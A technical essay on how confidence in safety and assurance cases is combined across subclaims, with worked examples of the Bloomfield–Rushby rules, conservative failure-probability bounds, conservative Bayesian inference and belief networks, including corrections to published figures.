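Three subclaims under one parent might be hazards that a design must control, situations that could arise next, separate legs, or stages of a procedure. An assessor whose confidences in them are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 needs a different calculation in each case. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a scheme in which the relationship between the subclaims determines the rule, and their March 2026 revision keeps it.

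### Four relationships between subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the doubt about a parent claim as an area, and each subclaim as covering part of it. They distinguish four arrangements:

- **Diverse** subclaims cover overlapping parts and fail independently, as testing and static analysis might. The assessor multiplies the doubts.
- **Partitioned** subclaims cover separate parts, such as different operating conditions. The assessor takes a weighted average.
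- **Contained** subclaims add nothing to the strongest one, because it already covers everything they cover. The assessor uses the highest single confidence.
- **Cumulative** subclaims build on each other in sequence, such as detecting an attack and then responding to it. The assessor multiplies conditional confidences.

When nobody knows how the subclaims overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules and investigating further if the choice of rule makes a significant difference. They also keep the product rule and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, since a low result from either can mean that a subclaim is weak or that the list of subclaims is very long.

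They compare the rules using confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The table below gives their results and, in the last column, what the three figures must mean for each rule to make sense.

| Rule | Result | What the figures must mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | The probability that each subclaim is true |
| Product rule | 0.612 | The same, for independent subclaims |
| Conditional chain (cumulative) | 0.761 | The probability of the first subclaim; conditional figures of 0.89 and 0.95 replace the other two |
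| Arithmetic mean (partitioned) | 0.85 | Confidence in the parent in each of three equally likely cases |
| Weighted average (partitioned) | 0.865 | The same, for cases with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Highest figure (contained) | 0.90 | Confidence in the parent from each leg alone |
| Product of doubts (diverse) | 0.997 | The same, for legs that fail independently |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that they reinterpret the inputs for the two averages. They had to, because partitioned subclaims cover separate parts of one area, and 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 add up to 2.55 times the whole area. They therefore treat each figure as confidence within its own case. (Their printed working for the weighted average swaps 0.85 and 0.80, which would give 0.86. The published 0.865 is correct for the original order.)

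The meaning of the figures also changes between other rows. Under the product rule, 0.80 is the probability that the third subclaim is true, but under the product of doubts it is the confidence in the parent that the third leg alone would justify. The table therefore shows results for different sets of beliefs that happen to use the same numbers, so an assessor can't collect three figures first and choose a rule afterwards.

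Rules for premises that must all hold give at most 0.80, the lowest input. Averages fall between 0.80 and 0.90, and rules for alternative legs give at least 0.90.

This undermines one of Bloomfield and Rushby's arguments for the scheme. They say that the partitioned and cumulative cases both reduce to the diverse case, and they take this uniformity as a sign that their treatment is correct. The partitioned case does reduce to the diverse case, with no overlap, but the cumulative case does not, whatever the overlap. The diverse case measures the area that at least one subclaim covers, which is at least 0.90 here, while the cumulative case measures the probability that all the subclaims are true, which is at most 0.80.

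### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby defend their approach by separating logical assessment from confidence. In the logical assessment, every subclaim must be true before an assessor accepts the parent. They apply this rule even to diverse subclaims, because they reject the idea that someone who dislikes one subclaim can rely on the other. They define confidence as the share of concerns that the subclaims have removed. Two subclaims can remove more concerns together than either does alone, so confidence in the parent can be higher than confidence in either subclaim.

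The logical assessment comes first, and its standard is demanding: no credible new information should be able to change the judgment.

The numbers are then useful for narrower purposes, such as deciding how much evidence a less critical system needs. Bloomfield and Rushby want a sound argument for every system, but would accept weaker evidence where failure would matter less.

It makes sense to separate the two assessments, but an assessor cannot choose a rule just by judging that the argument is sound. In a sound argument, the subclaims and sideclaim together guarantee the parent, and this can be true whether the subclaims are diverse, partitioned, contained or cumulative.

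Bloomfield and Rushby don't always follow this order in their examples. When they recalculate confidence in the seven-day claim from the AI safety case, they use 48 per cent confidence in the detection subclaim. The figure is illustrative, but an assessor who thinks a subclaim is more likely false than true could hardly have accepted it as true. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's procedure, the assessment would have stopped before the calculation.

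### Sufficient subclaims and necessary subclaims

Two questions about the meaning of the claims can rule out many answers before anyone chooses a formula:

- **Sufficiency:** do the subclaims together guarantee the parent?
- **Necessity:** does the parent guarantee each subclaim?

The table gives the possible confidence in the parent when the three subclaims have probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and any sideclaim needed for sufficiency is certain.

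| Relationship | Example | Possible confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Together sufficient, each necessary | "All three hazards are mitigated" | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Together sufficient, none necessary | A deadline divided into shorter time limits | 0.55 to 1 |
| Each necessary, not together sufficient | "The system is safe", with some hazards left off the list | 0 to 0.80 |
| Each sufficient alone | Three legs that each establish the claim | 0.90 to 1 |

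If the parent claim is "all three hazards are mitigated", it is true exactly when all three subclaims are true, so coherent confidence in it cannot exceed 0.80, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. An assessor who labels the hazards as partitioned and reports 0.85 has made an error, even if every input is reasonable.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of multi-component systems, narrows a range of this kind by measuring how the components perform when they run together. This could also help with claims about repeated operations, but an assessor judging whether a single specification is correct has no such measurements to use.

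When the subclaims are sufficient but not necessary, the parent may be more probable than any of them because it can be true in other ways. For example, the subclaims of the seven-day claim set limits of one, five and one days, but the developer would also meet the deadline by taking two, four and one days, which would make the detection subclaim false. Even with proper conditional figures, the chain rule gives only the probability that the developer meets all three limits. The 0.22 that Bloomfield and Rushby call exact could therefore be well below the correct confidence in the seven-day claim.

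Sometimes only some of the premises are necessary. In the braking case, T requires adequate control of loss of braking (H1) and unwanted braking (H2), but it does not require W, the claim that the hazard list is complete, because an overlooked hazard could be harmless. Confidence in T therefore can't exceed the 0.90 for H2, but it can exceed confidence in W.

This also limits *q*, the probability that T is true when a premise has failed. With *s* at 0.85, *q* can be at most one third. The earlier illustration set *q* to 0.6, which gave T a confidence of 0.94. Those values would be coherent only if a design could be "acceptably safe" without adequately controlling unwanted braking.

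A weighted average can seem to exceed the limit set by the weakest subclaim. Suppose the parent is "the car stays under control at the next dangerous moment", and exactly one of three road conditions will apply. If the parent is true, the car stays under control in whichever condition applies, yet the average confidence of 0.865 is higher than the 0.80 for one of the conditions.

This is because 0.80 is confidence in control *if* that condition applies. The condition has a probability of 0.2, so the chance that it applies and the car loses control is 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.04. The corresponding chances for the other two conditions are 0.05 and 0.045. Only one condition can apply, so these doubts add up to 0.135, leaving 0.865. The weighted average is therefore the sum of doubts applied to a different set of claims, whose probabilities are 0.95, 0.955 and 0.96, and it stays within the limit for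 those claims.

Herd and colleagues also choose a rule based on the purpose of a step. They use a conjunction when an author divides a claim into parts, a disjunction for alternative lines of argument, and an operation called fusion when redundant evidence strengthens one claim. For each link, they ask how confident the assessor would be in the conclusion if the premises held, and how confident if they failed. These are numerical versions of the sufficiency and necessity questions.

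Herd and colleagues assume in their worked example that the conclusion is false whenever its premises fail. They describe this as a conservative choice that treats the premises as necessary. The assumption suits a claim that all hazards are under control, but it is too severe for a link from test evidence to a claim about software, since the software may be correct even if the testing was poor.

### The software-testing example

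The same questions apply to the argument that software is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby reach 96 per cent confidence in it by averaging their confidence in three subclaims: the software passed its tests (97 per cent), the specification is correct (99 per cent) and the test oracle is correct (92 per cent).

The three subclaims don't guarantee correct software by themselves. A program can pass every test against a correct specification and still fail on an input nobody tried. Bloomfield and Rushby attach a sideclaim that cites a theory of testing, which would have to rule out such failures. Their full diagram also includes a subclaim about how the developers generated the tests, but they omit it from the calculation for simplicity.

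None of the three subclaims is necessary either. Software can do what its users need despite an error in the written specification. A faulty oracle doesn't make the software faulty, and it may cause a correct program to fail its tests.

If the testing theory closed the gap completely, the three figures would allow any confidence from 88 to 100 per cent. Without the theory, they set no lower limit. The relationship between the claims gives no reason to prefer 96 per cent to 90 or 99 per cent. An average could never exceed the highest of the three figures, but Bloomfield and Rushby's own belief network for the example, which uses invented probabilities, puts confidence in the software above 99 per cent once the tests pass.

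They then strengthen the case by adding two subclaims beneath the oracle: the specification is testable, and reviewers have checked the oracle. Each has a confidence of 98 per cent. Averaging these figures raises confidence in the oracle from 92 to 98 per cent, and in the software from 96 to 98 per cent.

New evidence about the oracle should raise confidence, but the size of the increase depends on the label. If the oracle's correctness required both subclaims and they were independent, multiplying their confidences would give about 96 per cent. If each were an independent leg, multiplying their doubts would give 99.96 per cent confidence. A testable specification can't establish a correct oracle by itself, so it isn't a leg. It also isn't one of several alternative situations, so averaging doesn't fit.

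### Changing the label and splitting a subclaim

Changing a label can affect the result much more than splitting a subclaim carelessly. In a careless split, an author might replace the subclaim at 0.90 with two smaller ones, and the assessor might copy 0.90 to both.

| Rule | Original three subclaims | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Product rule | 0.612 | 0.551 |
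| Arithmetic mean | 0.85 | 0.863 |
| Highest figure | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

The split changes the result by at most 0.10. Relabelling the original subclaims from independent premises to diverse legs raises it by 0.385, from 0.612 to 0.997. The author would have to replace the 0.90 subclaim with eleven copies of itself to lower the product by as much. In the AI example, the branch figures of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 give 0.22 under the cumulative label, 0.62 as an equal-weight average and 0.96 under the diverse label.

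The invariance test therefore needs to cover labels as well as boxes. A new label should not change confidence if the claims, the evidence and the meaning of the figures stay the same. Relabelling is legitimate when it corrects a mistake about how the claims relate, but the assessor then has to check what the original figures meant.

Graydon and Holloway noticed that the techniques they reviewed left analysts to choose the rule for combining claims, without strict guidelines. They doubted whether anyone could write such guidelines.

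They also proposed experiments in which people would build safety arguments for the same system, to check whether different but acceptable arguments lead to similar confidence. A simpler experiment for Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme would give several assessors the same finished argument and ask them to label each step. If they often disagreed, the final figure would depend heavily on who assessed the case. Bloomfield and Rushby support the scheme with derivations and worked examples, which can't show how consistently other people would apply it.

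### What a reviewer should look for in the sideclaim

In Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, diverse subclaims have a sideclaim about whether they are enough, and partitioned subclaims have one about whether they are disjoint and complete. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* adds that a division over components may need a sideclaim that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. For example, a brake is free of asbestos if all its parts are, but it can be dangerous even if each part is safe.

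These conditions mainly establish sufficiency. To check the choice of rule, a reviewer also needs the author to state which subclaims are necessary and what each figure means:

| Choice of rule | What the author should state |
|---|---|
| All subclaims needed | Why the list is complete, and whether the parent could be true if any subclaim were false |
| Partitioned | Why exactly one case applies, where the weights come from, and which single occasion the parent concerns |
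| Diverse | Why each leg could establish the parent alone, which assumptions the legs share, and why they should fail independently |
| Contained | Why the strongest leg could establish the parent alone |
| Cumulative | The order of the stages, what each figure assumes about earlier stages, and whether success in one stage can make up for failure in another |

If the author can't justify one of these choices, the assessor can still report the range that follows from sufficiency and necessity.

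Confidence in the sideclaim needs the same scrutiny, because Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by it under every label. Graydon and Holloway tested a belief network from Xingyu Zhao and colleagues by lowering confidence in the hazard list's completeness from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent. Confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby's formula lowers confidence in safety from 89.9 to 0.009 per cent for the same change, although they would reject the second case as unsound before calculating. They consider these values appropriate, but 0.009 per cent is only a lower bound. If the list is almost certainly incomplete, confidence in safety should return to roughly the level the assessor would have without the list. That might be 20 per cent for a new design or 80 per cent for one with a long service record.

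## Conservative bounds on the probability of failure

An assessor may be fairly confident that a protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000. An operator needs to know how likely the system is to fail the next time it has to act, which depends on both the claimed bound and the assessor's doubt that the bound holds.

The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station raised this problem. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, recalls that the reactor's protection system needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10 million. At first, the software-based primary system was supposed to achieve 1 in 10,000 and a simpler hardware system 1 in 1,000. The regulators weren't confident enough in the first figure, so they accepted 1 in 1,000 for the software after deciding that the hardware system was ten times better than they had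 thought. According to Littlewood, they apparently had some confidence in 1 in 10,000, claimed only 1 in 1,000, and then treated the weaker claim as true. He asked what happens to the remaining doubt, such as the other 10 per cent when a regulator is 90 per cent confident.

### From a claim and a doubt to one probability

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, proposed an upper bound on the probability that a system fails on its next demand when an assessor will say only that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below *y*, with confidence 1 − *x*.

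For any full set of beliefs about the pfd, the probability of failure on the next demand is the average pfd, with each possible value weighted by its probability. Many sets of beliefs fit the assessor's one statement. To find the worst, move all the probability to the highest pfd that the statement allows. The probability 1 − *x* goes to a pfd of *y*, and the doubt *x* goes to a pfd of 1, which means certain failure. The average is then

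(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is "chain of confidence" reasoning with the most pessimistic possible assumption about what happens if the claim is wrong.

If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car's brakes fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 presses of the pedal, the bound is 0.1 + 0.0001 − 0.00001 = 0.10009, or about one in ten. Almost all of it comes from the assessor's 10 per cent doubt, so strengthening the claim to 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence lowers the bound only to 0.10001, whereas raising confidence in the original claim to 99 per cent lowers it to 0.0101.

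Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which the target probability of failure is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who relies on the stronger claim of 1 in 10,000 needs 99.91 per cent confidence in it, because the doubt of 0.0009 plus the claimed probability of 0.0001 is 0.001 (the product *xy* is negligible). So a claim ten times stronger than necessary doesn't help unless the doubt is also below 1 in 1,000. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the assessor would need more than 99.999 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts would be unlikely to express such confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

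Believing that the system might be perfect barely lowers the bound. Even if all of the assessor's 90 per cent confidence in the brakes were confidence that they never fail, the bound would still be 0.1. It would fall much further, to about 0.001, if the assessor were sure that the true pfd was at most 100 times the claimed one. Bloomfield and colleagues mention using such a limit but warn that it is harder to defend.

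### One set of tests, many bounds

The bound can be far above the average pfd implied by an assessor's beliefs. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the pfd of a safety function. Three were very doubtful. The others were about 90 per cent confident that the pfd was below 0.01, and their beliefs implied an average pfd of about 0.01. From that statement of confidence alone, the formula gives 0.109, about eleven times that average.

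The bound also depends on which pair of claim and confidence level the assessor chooses. Littlewood points out that a single set of test results supports an unlimited number of such pairs. The 4,602 failure-free demands that justify 99 per cent confidence in a pfd below 0.001 also justify 90 per cent confidence in one below 0.0005 and 50 per cent in one below 0.00015. The table gives the formula's bound for each of these pairs and for one more from the same calculation.

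| Claimed pfd | Confidence | Bound on failure at the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00015 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Below 0.0005 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Below 0.001 | 99% | 0.011 |
| Below 0.0018 | 99.975% | 0.002 |

These confidence figures are correct for an assessor who considered every pfd equally likely before the tests. For that assessor, the probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.0002. All four bounds are valid, but the lowest is about nine times this probability and the highest is more than 2,000 times it.

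Using all four statements together lowers the bound to about 0.0006, three times the assessor's actual figure. Half the probability goes to 0.00015, the next 40 per cent to 0.0005, and so on, leaving only 0.00025 at certain failure. If the assessor keeps the earlier statements, adding another can only tighten the bound or leave it unchanged, because it rules out some sets of beliefs and admits no new ones. Replacing one statement with another can move the bound either way.

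### Treating test results as evidence

After thousands of successful tests, it makes little sense to place the doubt at a pfd of 1, because such a system would have failed the first test. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) therefore separates the assessor's initial belief from the test results. The assessor makes one statement before testing, and the method then uses Bayes' theorem to update every prior distribution consistent with that statement.

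They proved that the worst initial beliefs still involve only two values, with probability 1 − *x* at *y* and probability *x* at some higher pfd, *z*. The worst *z* is high enough to make failure likely but low enough for the system to have plausibly survived the tests. For small *x* and *y*, it is about 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* demands without failure, so after ten such demands it is roughly 0.09, not 1.

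The table shows their bounds for an initial claim that the pfd is below 0.0005.

| Demands without failure | Initial confidence 90% | Initial confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

A few tests can therefore justify the informal reasoning used in real safety cases. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 99 per cent confident in a pfd below 1 in 100,000 and concludes that it is certainly safe to claim 1 in 1,000. Without test results, the bound is 0.01001, ten times the claimed value. After four demands without failure, their formula gives about 0.0008, which supports the claim. As with any testing leg, the demands must represent real use and the oracle must be correct.

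The bound never falls below *y*, however many tests the system passes, because the worst initial beliefs put no probability on any lower value. The assessor could state a second, lower point, but experts are poor at judging such extreme probabilities. The assessor could instead give some initial probability to the system having no faults. With 99 per cent confidence in the original claim and 1,000 successful demands, a 10 per cent chance of perfection lowers the bound from about 0.0005 to 0.0004, and a 90 per cent chance lowers it to about 0.00003. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to argue that a simple, carefully verified system might be perfect than that a faulty one almost never fails.

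They also warn against calculating the chance of surviving *m* demands as (1 − *b*)ᵐ, where *b* is a bound on the probability of failure on one demand. This shortcut is safe, because the average chance of survival is never lower than the value calculated from the average pfd, but it can be very loose. For the assessor with 99.91 per cent confidence in 1 in 10,000, it gives a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 demands, when the assessor's statement implies at least 90 per cent.

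### Passing subsystem figures up a wider case

Bishop and colleagues wanted to simplify the calculations in large safety cases. An assessor would find a conservative pfd for each subsystem, then use it as the true value in the calculation for the whole system.

This works when every subsystem has to function, because the subsystem bounds then add, by the same union bound as the sum of doubts.

Suppose a system has five such subsystems, and the assessor is 99.9 per cent confident that each has a pfd below 0.00001. The bound for each is 0.00101, and the five bounds sum to 0.00505. But if all five claims share the same 0.001 doubt, for example that the simulator used to test all five subsystems was faulty, that doubt should count only once. The bound is then 0.001 for the shared doubt plus about 0.00005 for the five claimed pfds, or 0.00105.

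With the same simulator and twenty subsystems, the separate bounds would add up to at least 0.02. Each extra subsystem moves the total further from the assessor's belief. As with the sum of doubts, the total would be the right worst case only if the doubts never overlapped. Dividing an argument therefore keeps a valid bound valid, provided the new figures are consistent with the assessor's beliefs, but it can make the bound much less informative.

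Multiplying conservative figures for the parts of a backup system doesn't necessarily give a conservative figure for the whole, although Bishop and colleagues suggest that conservative subsystem figures make any claim about the wider system conservative. Suppose a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down. The assessor is 99.9 per cent confident that each channel has a pfd below 0.0001, which gives each a conservative bound of 0.0011 on its probability of failure. Multiplying the two bounds gives about 1.2 in a million. But if a single shared mistake, with probability 0.001, would make both channels certain to fail, the probability that both fail is about 1 in 1,000, more than 800 times higher. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, address systems in which an assessor can't be certain that the channels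 fail independently. Without further information, the safe figure for both channels failing is the smaller of their two bounds, here 0.0011.

Separate subsystem bounds are sometimes unnecessary. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, calculate a bound for the whole system directly from tests of its components. They use classical confidence limits rather than an assessor's beliefs. These limits exclude pfds that would have made the test results very unlikely.

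Suppose three components must all work, and each passes 1,000 tests. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on each component's pfd is about 0.003, and the three limits add up to 0.009. Bishop and Povyakalo's method gives 0.003 for the whole system. Adding the limits treats all three components as having a pfd of 0.003 at once. If they did, the 3,000 tests should have produced about nine failures, so seeing no failures would be extremely unlikely. The test results are consistent with one component being that bad, but not all three.

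### Conservative Bayesian inference

Later work has extended Bishop and colleagues' approach, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method uses the test results to update every prior (a full set of beliefs held before testing) that fits those statements, then gives the most pessimistic result.

Bloomfield and Rushby want to use confidence in the top claim as an input to a statistical method that gives conservative bounds on the probability of failure. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, because *n* hours without failure give only about a 50 per cent chance of another *n*. They say that if the assurance case justifies 95 per cent confidence that the system has no critical faults, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely. The chance of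 those 10*n* hours passing without failure is about 96 per cent when we assume the worst possible failure rate for a system that does have critical faults.

The way an author divides an assurance case can affect predictions of how the system will behave, even when the system and the test results stay the same. If a split lowered confidence that the system has no critical faults from 0.95 to 0.599, as the product rule did for the ten speed bands, the worst-case chance of another 10*n* failure-free hours would fall from 96 to 68 per cent.

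*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for an assessor who states the probability that the pfd lies in each of any number of intervals. As the intervals narrow, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer from a fully specified prior.

Stating only a few intervals can greatly increase the number of successful demands an assessor needs. An assessor who initially considers every pfd equally likely needs 4,602 successful demands to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad described the same prior using only three intervals and found that the worst case required between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where they placed one boundary. Moving that boundary closer to zero first reduced the number required and then raised it, because each move replaces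 a statement about the prior rather than adding one. After a single failure, the worst case required about six or seven times as many demands as the full prior. If the assessor states only two intervals, one failure lowers the worst-case chance of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that no prior is the worst for every purpose, and that using the worst prior for one measure to calculate another leads to unjustified optimism. An assessor therefore has to search for the worst prior again when the claim changes from, say, the average pfd to confidence that the pfd is below a limit.

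Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to the example of a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most 0.0001 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the researchers report a worst-case confidence of 84.4 per cent that the chance of failure per scenario in summer is at most 0.001. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to 89.9 per cent.

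Those figures are too high to be worst cases. The following prior fits all the assessor's statements:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 0.001 |
| 10% | Just above 0.001 | Just above 0.001 |

Updating this prior gives 0.827 with the summer evidence alone and 0.847 with both seasons, so the winter evidence still helps, but less than the published example suggests. A conservative method's guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst prior.

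### When merging evidence makes a bound optimistic

A bound can also mislead an assessor who leaves out relevant information. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car continue or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Some records count these two kinds of failure separately, while others give only the total.

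The distinction does not affect the bound when there are no failures. In the example, the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the monitor meets a very demanding target and wants 95 per cent confidence in a limit on its failure rate. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. The table shows roughly how many further correct decisions would restore 95 per cent confidence.

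| What the assessor uses | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| The total number of failures | 10 billion |
| The type of failure, with a minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type | 10 trillion |
| The type of failure, with a minimum only for the overall rate | No number is enough |

In the last row, the assessor's statements leave open that a good monitor almost never makes this type of mistake. This is the case under the worst prior, so a single mistake becomes overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad. Setting a minimum rate for each type of mistake rules out the most extreme version of this argument.

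Calculating the bound from the total number of failures is correct when the assessor knows only the total, but it is not conservative when the assessor also knows the failures' types and ignores them. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the bound for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest confidence. The result is then conservative whatever the missing records would have shown.

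A bound can still hold after a claim is divided into equivalent subclaims, because the assessor has the same information as before. But merging the evidence for a claim by combining two kinds of failure into one count discards information, so an upper bound on risk calculated from the merged count can be too low.

The statistical model matters for similar reasons. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for doubt about whether test results are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate that, with some doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence first rises as the monitor makes more correct decisions but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may mean only that easy conditions have persisted.

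### Comparing designs by their bounds

Excess conservatism is fairly safe when a regulator accepts or rejects a single system against a fixed limit. If a valid upper bound is below the limit, so is the assessor's actual probability of failure. If the bound is above the limit, the regulator may reject a good system or demand unnecessary tests. Rejecting a good system could also reduce safety if it would have replaced a worse one.

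Comparing designs is riskier because the excess can differ between them. Suppose the assessor is 99.8 per cent confident that design A has a pfd below 0.00005, which gives a bound of about 0.00205. Design B is the system with five subsystems and a shared doubt of 0.001 about the simulator. Adding its subsystem bounds gives 0.00505, so A looks more than twice as safe. Counting the shared doubt once gives B a bound of 0.00105, about half of A's. The ranking changes because the author divided B's case into subsystems but not A's.

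Bishop and Povyakalo found a similar effect when comparing identical and diverse software. Their example system has three channels and works if at least two of them do. With 1,000 successful tests on each channel, the 95 per cent bound is about 0.001 for identical software and 0.0015 for diverse software. If the developers instead run 2,800 tests on one channel and 100 on each of the others, the bound for diverse software rises to 0.015, but the bound for identical software doesn't change.

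All 3,000 tests of identical software run the same program. With diverse software, in the worst case the two least-tested channels have the same fault, so only the tests of those two count. The bounds are valid, but they don't account for diversity making shared faults less likely. Bishop and Povyakalo say that a limit on shared faults could lower the bound for diverse software, but they think the limit would be hard to justify without more research. A developer who chose identical software because of its lower bound would be mistaking a lack of evidence about shared faults for evidence against diversity.

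A lower bound helps show whether the assessor's stated beliefs support a ranking of designs. If the assessor states only confidence 1 − *x* in a pfd below *y*, the lowest possible probability of failure is *xy*, which comes from placing the confidence at a pfd of zero and the doubt just above *y*. For design A, the probability of failure on the next demand could be anywhere from one in ten million to about 1 in 500. If another design's range overlaps this one, the stated beliefs don't establish which design is safer, even if one has a much lower upper bound.

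## Belief networks, Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic

Design B looked worse than design A because five separate bounds could not show that all five sets of tests used the same simulator. A belief network lets an assessor state that dependence. Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence, either of which can be what a single confidence figure of 0.5 means.

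### One test rig behind two subclaims

In a belief network such as Littlewood and Wright's, each node represents an uncertain quantity. Arrows lead to it from the nodes it directly depends on, and a table gives its probabilities for every combination of their values. Software multiplies the relevant table entries to get the probability of each complete scenario, then adds up the probabilities of the scenarios of interest.

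Suppose the evidence for both H1 (loss of braking) and H2 (unwanted braking) comes from one test rig. The network then needs a third node, R, for the claim that the rig behaves like the real car, with arrows to H1 and H2. The assessor gives R a probability of 0.9. H1 and H2 each have a probability of 0.98 if R is true and 0.5 if R is false. If the assessor knew whether R was true, learning about H1 would not change the probability of H2, or vice versa.

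Confidence in each subclaim is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932. The probability that both are true is

0.9 × 0.98² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.889.

A calculation that follows the tree multiplies the 0.932 from each branch to get 0.869, which counts the doubt about the rig twice. With ten subclaims that depend on the rig in the same way, the network gives 0.74 and the tree gives 0.49.

Double counting can also make a score too high. If the two boxes were alternative legs for a single claim, multiplying their doubts would give a doubt of 0.005, while the network would give 0.025.

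Splitting a claim can still change the confidence that the network gives. Suppose the author replaces H1 with H1a and H1b, draws an arrow from R to each, and copies H1's table to both. Confidence that both parts are true is now 0.889, down from 0.932 for the same claim. To keep 0.932 without an arrow between the parts, the assessor would have to enter about 0.990 and 0.707 in each table in place of 0.98 and 0.5. If the parts share a cause of failure other than the rig, the network also needs an arrow or a node for it. The software calculates the answer correctly from the tables, but it can't check that the tables for two networks describe the same beliefs.

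### Networks copied from the diagram

The quickest way to decide where the arrows go in a belief network is to copy the structure of the argument. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli built their pitot-probe network roughly this way, from part of a GSN argument about an experimental NASA unmanned aircraft. The claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. They thought software might be able to build such networks from the GSN structure, but listed the validity of the independence assumptions as an open question.

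Each node in their network has five levels, from very low to very high confidence. They model each node above the leaves with a bell curve centred on the weighted average of the nodes that feed it, with a variance of one divided by the sum of the weights. For example, confidence that the computation is correct is based on the average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof of the code. Each has a weight of 100, so the variance is 1/200, or 0.005.

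Suppose confidence is 0.6 in the specification and 0.9 in the proof, which puts the centre at 0.75. If the author splits the proof into one part for each half of the code, and gives each part a confidence of 0.9 and a weight of 100, the centre rises to 0.80 and the variance falls to 0.0033, so the result also appears more certain. Giving each part a weight of 50 instead would restore the original centre and variance, as with the weighted averages over hazards.

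Bloomfield and Rushby object that a network with the same shape as the argument has the complexity of a belief network without its main advantage, the ability to model how subclaims depend on one another. An argument diagram doesn't contain that information, so they conclude that nobody can derive the network from it automatically and that building one takes "a creative act".

### A network built by hand

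Their own network for the software-testing example shows what the extra arrows do. The specification has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. If it is correct, so is the software with probability 99 per cent; if not, 50 per cent. A further node records whether the specification is testable, which is 95 per cent likely for a correct specification and 20 per cent for a wrong one. The test oracle depends on both:

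| Specification | Testable | Chance that the oracle is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 99% |
| Correct | No | 70% |
| Wrong | Yes | 2% |
| Wrong | No | 1% |

Correct software always passes with a correct oracle and half the time with a faulty one. Faulty software passes 5 per cent of the time with a correct oracle and, according to the printed table, 30 per cent of the time with a faulty one.

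The published results all fit a value of about 86 per cent rather than that last figure. This is what 30 becomes if software rescales 30 and 5 to add up to 100 per cent. The table below gives the published results, the results from the printed inputs, and the effect of cutting the oracle's links to the specification and its testability while keeping its overall reliability at 96.6 per cent.

| | Published | From the printed inputs | Oracle's links cut |
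|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that faulty software passes | 33.1% | 13.7% | 5.9% |
| Confidence in the software after a pass | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Confidence in the software after a failure | 59.2% | 53.0% | 54.5% |

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from the published figures that the testing is rather weak evidence. With the printed inputs, the evidence is much stronger, although faulty software still passes about one time in seven.

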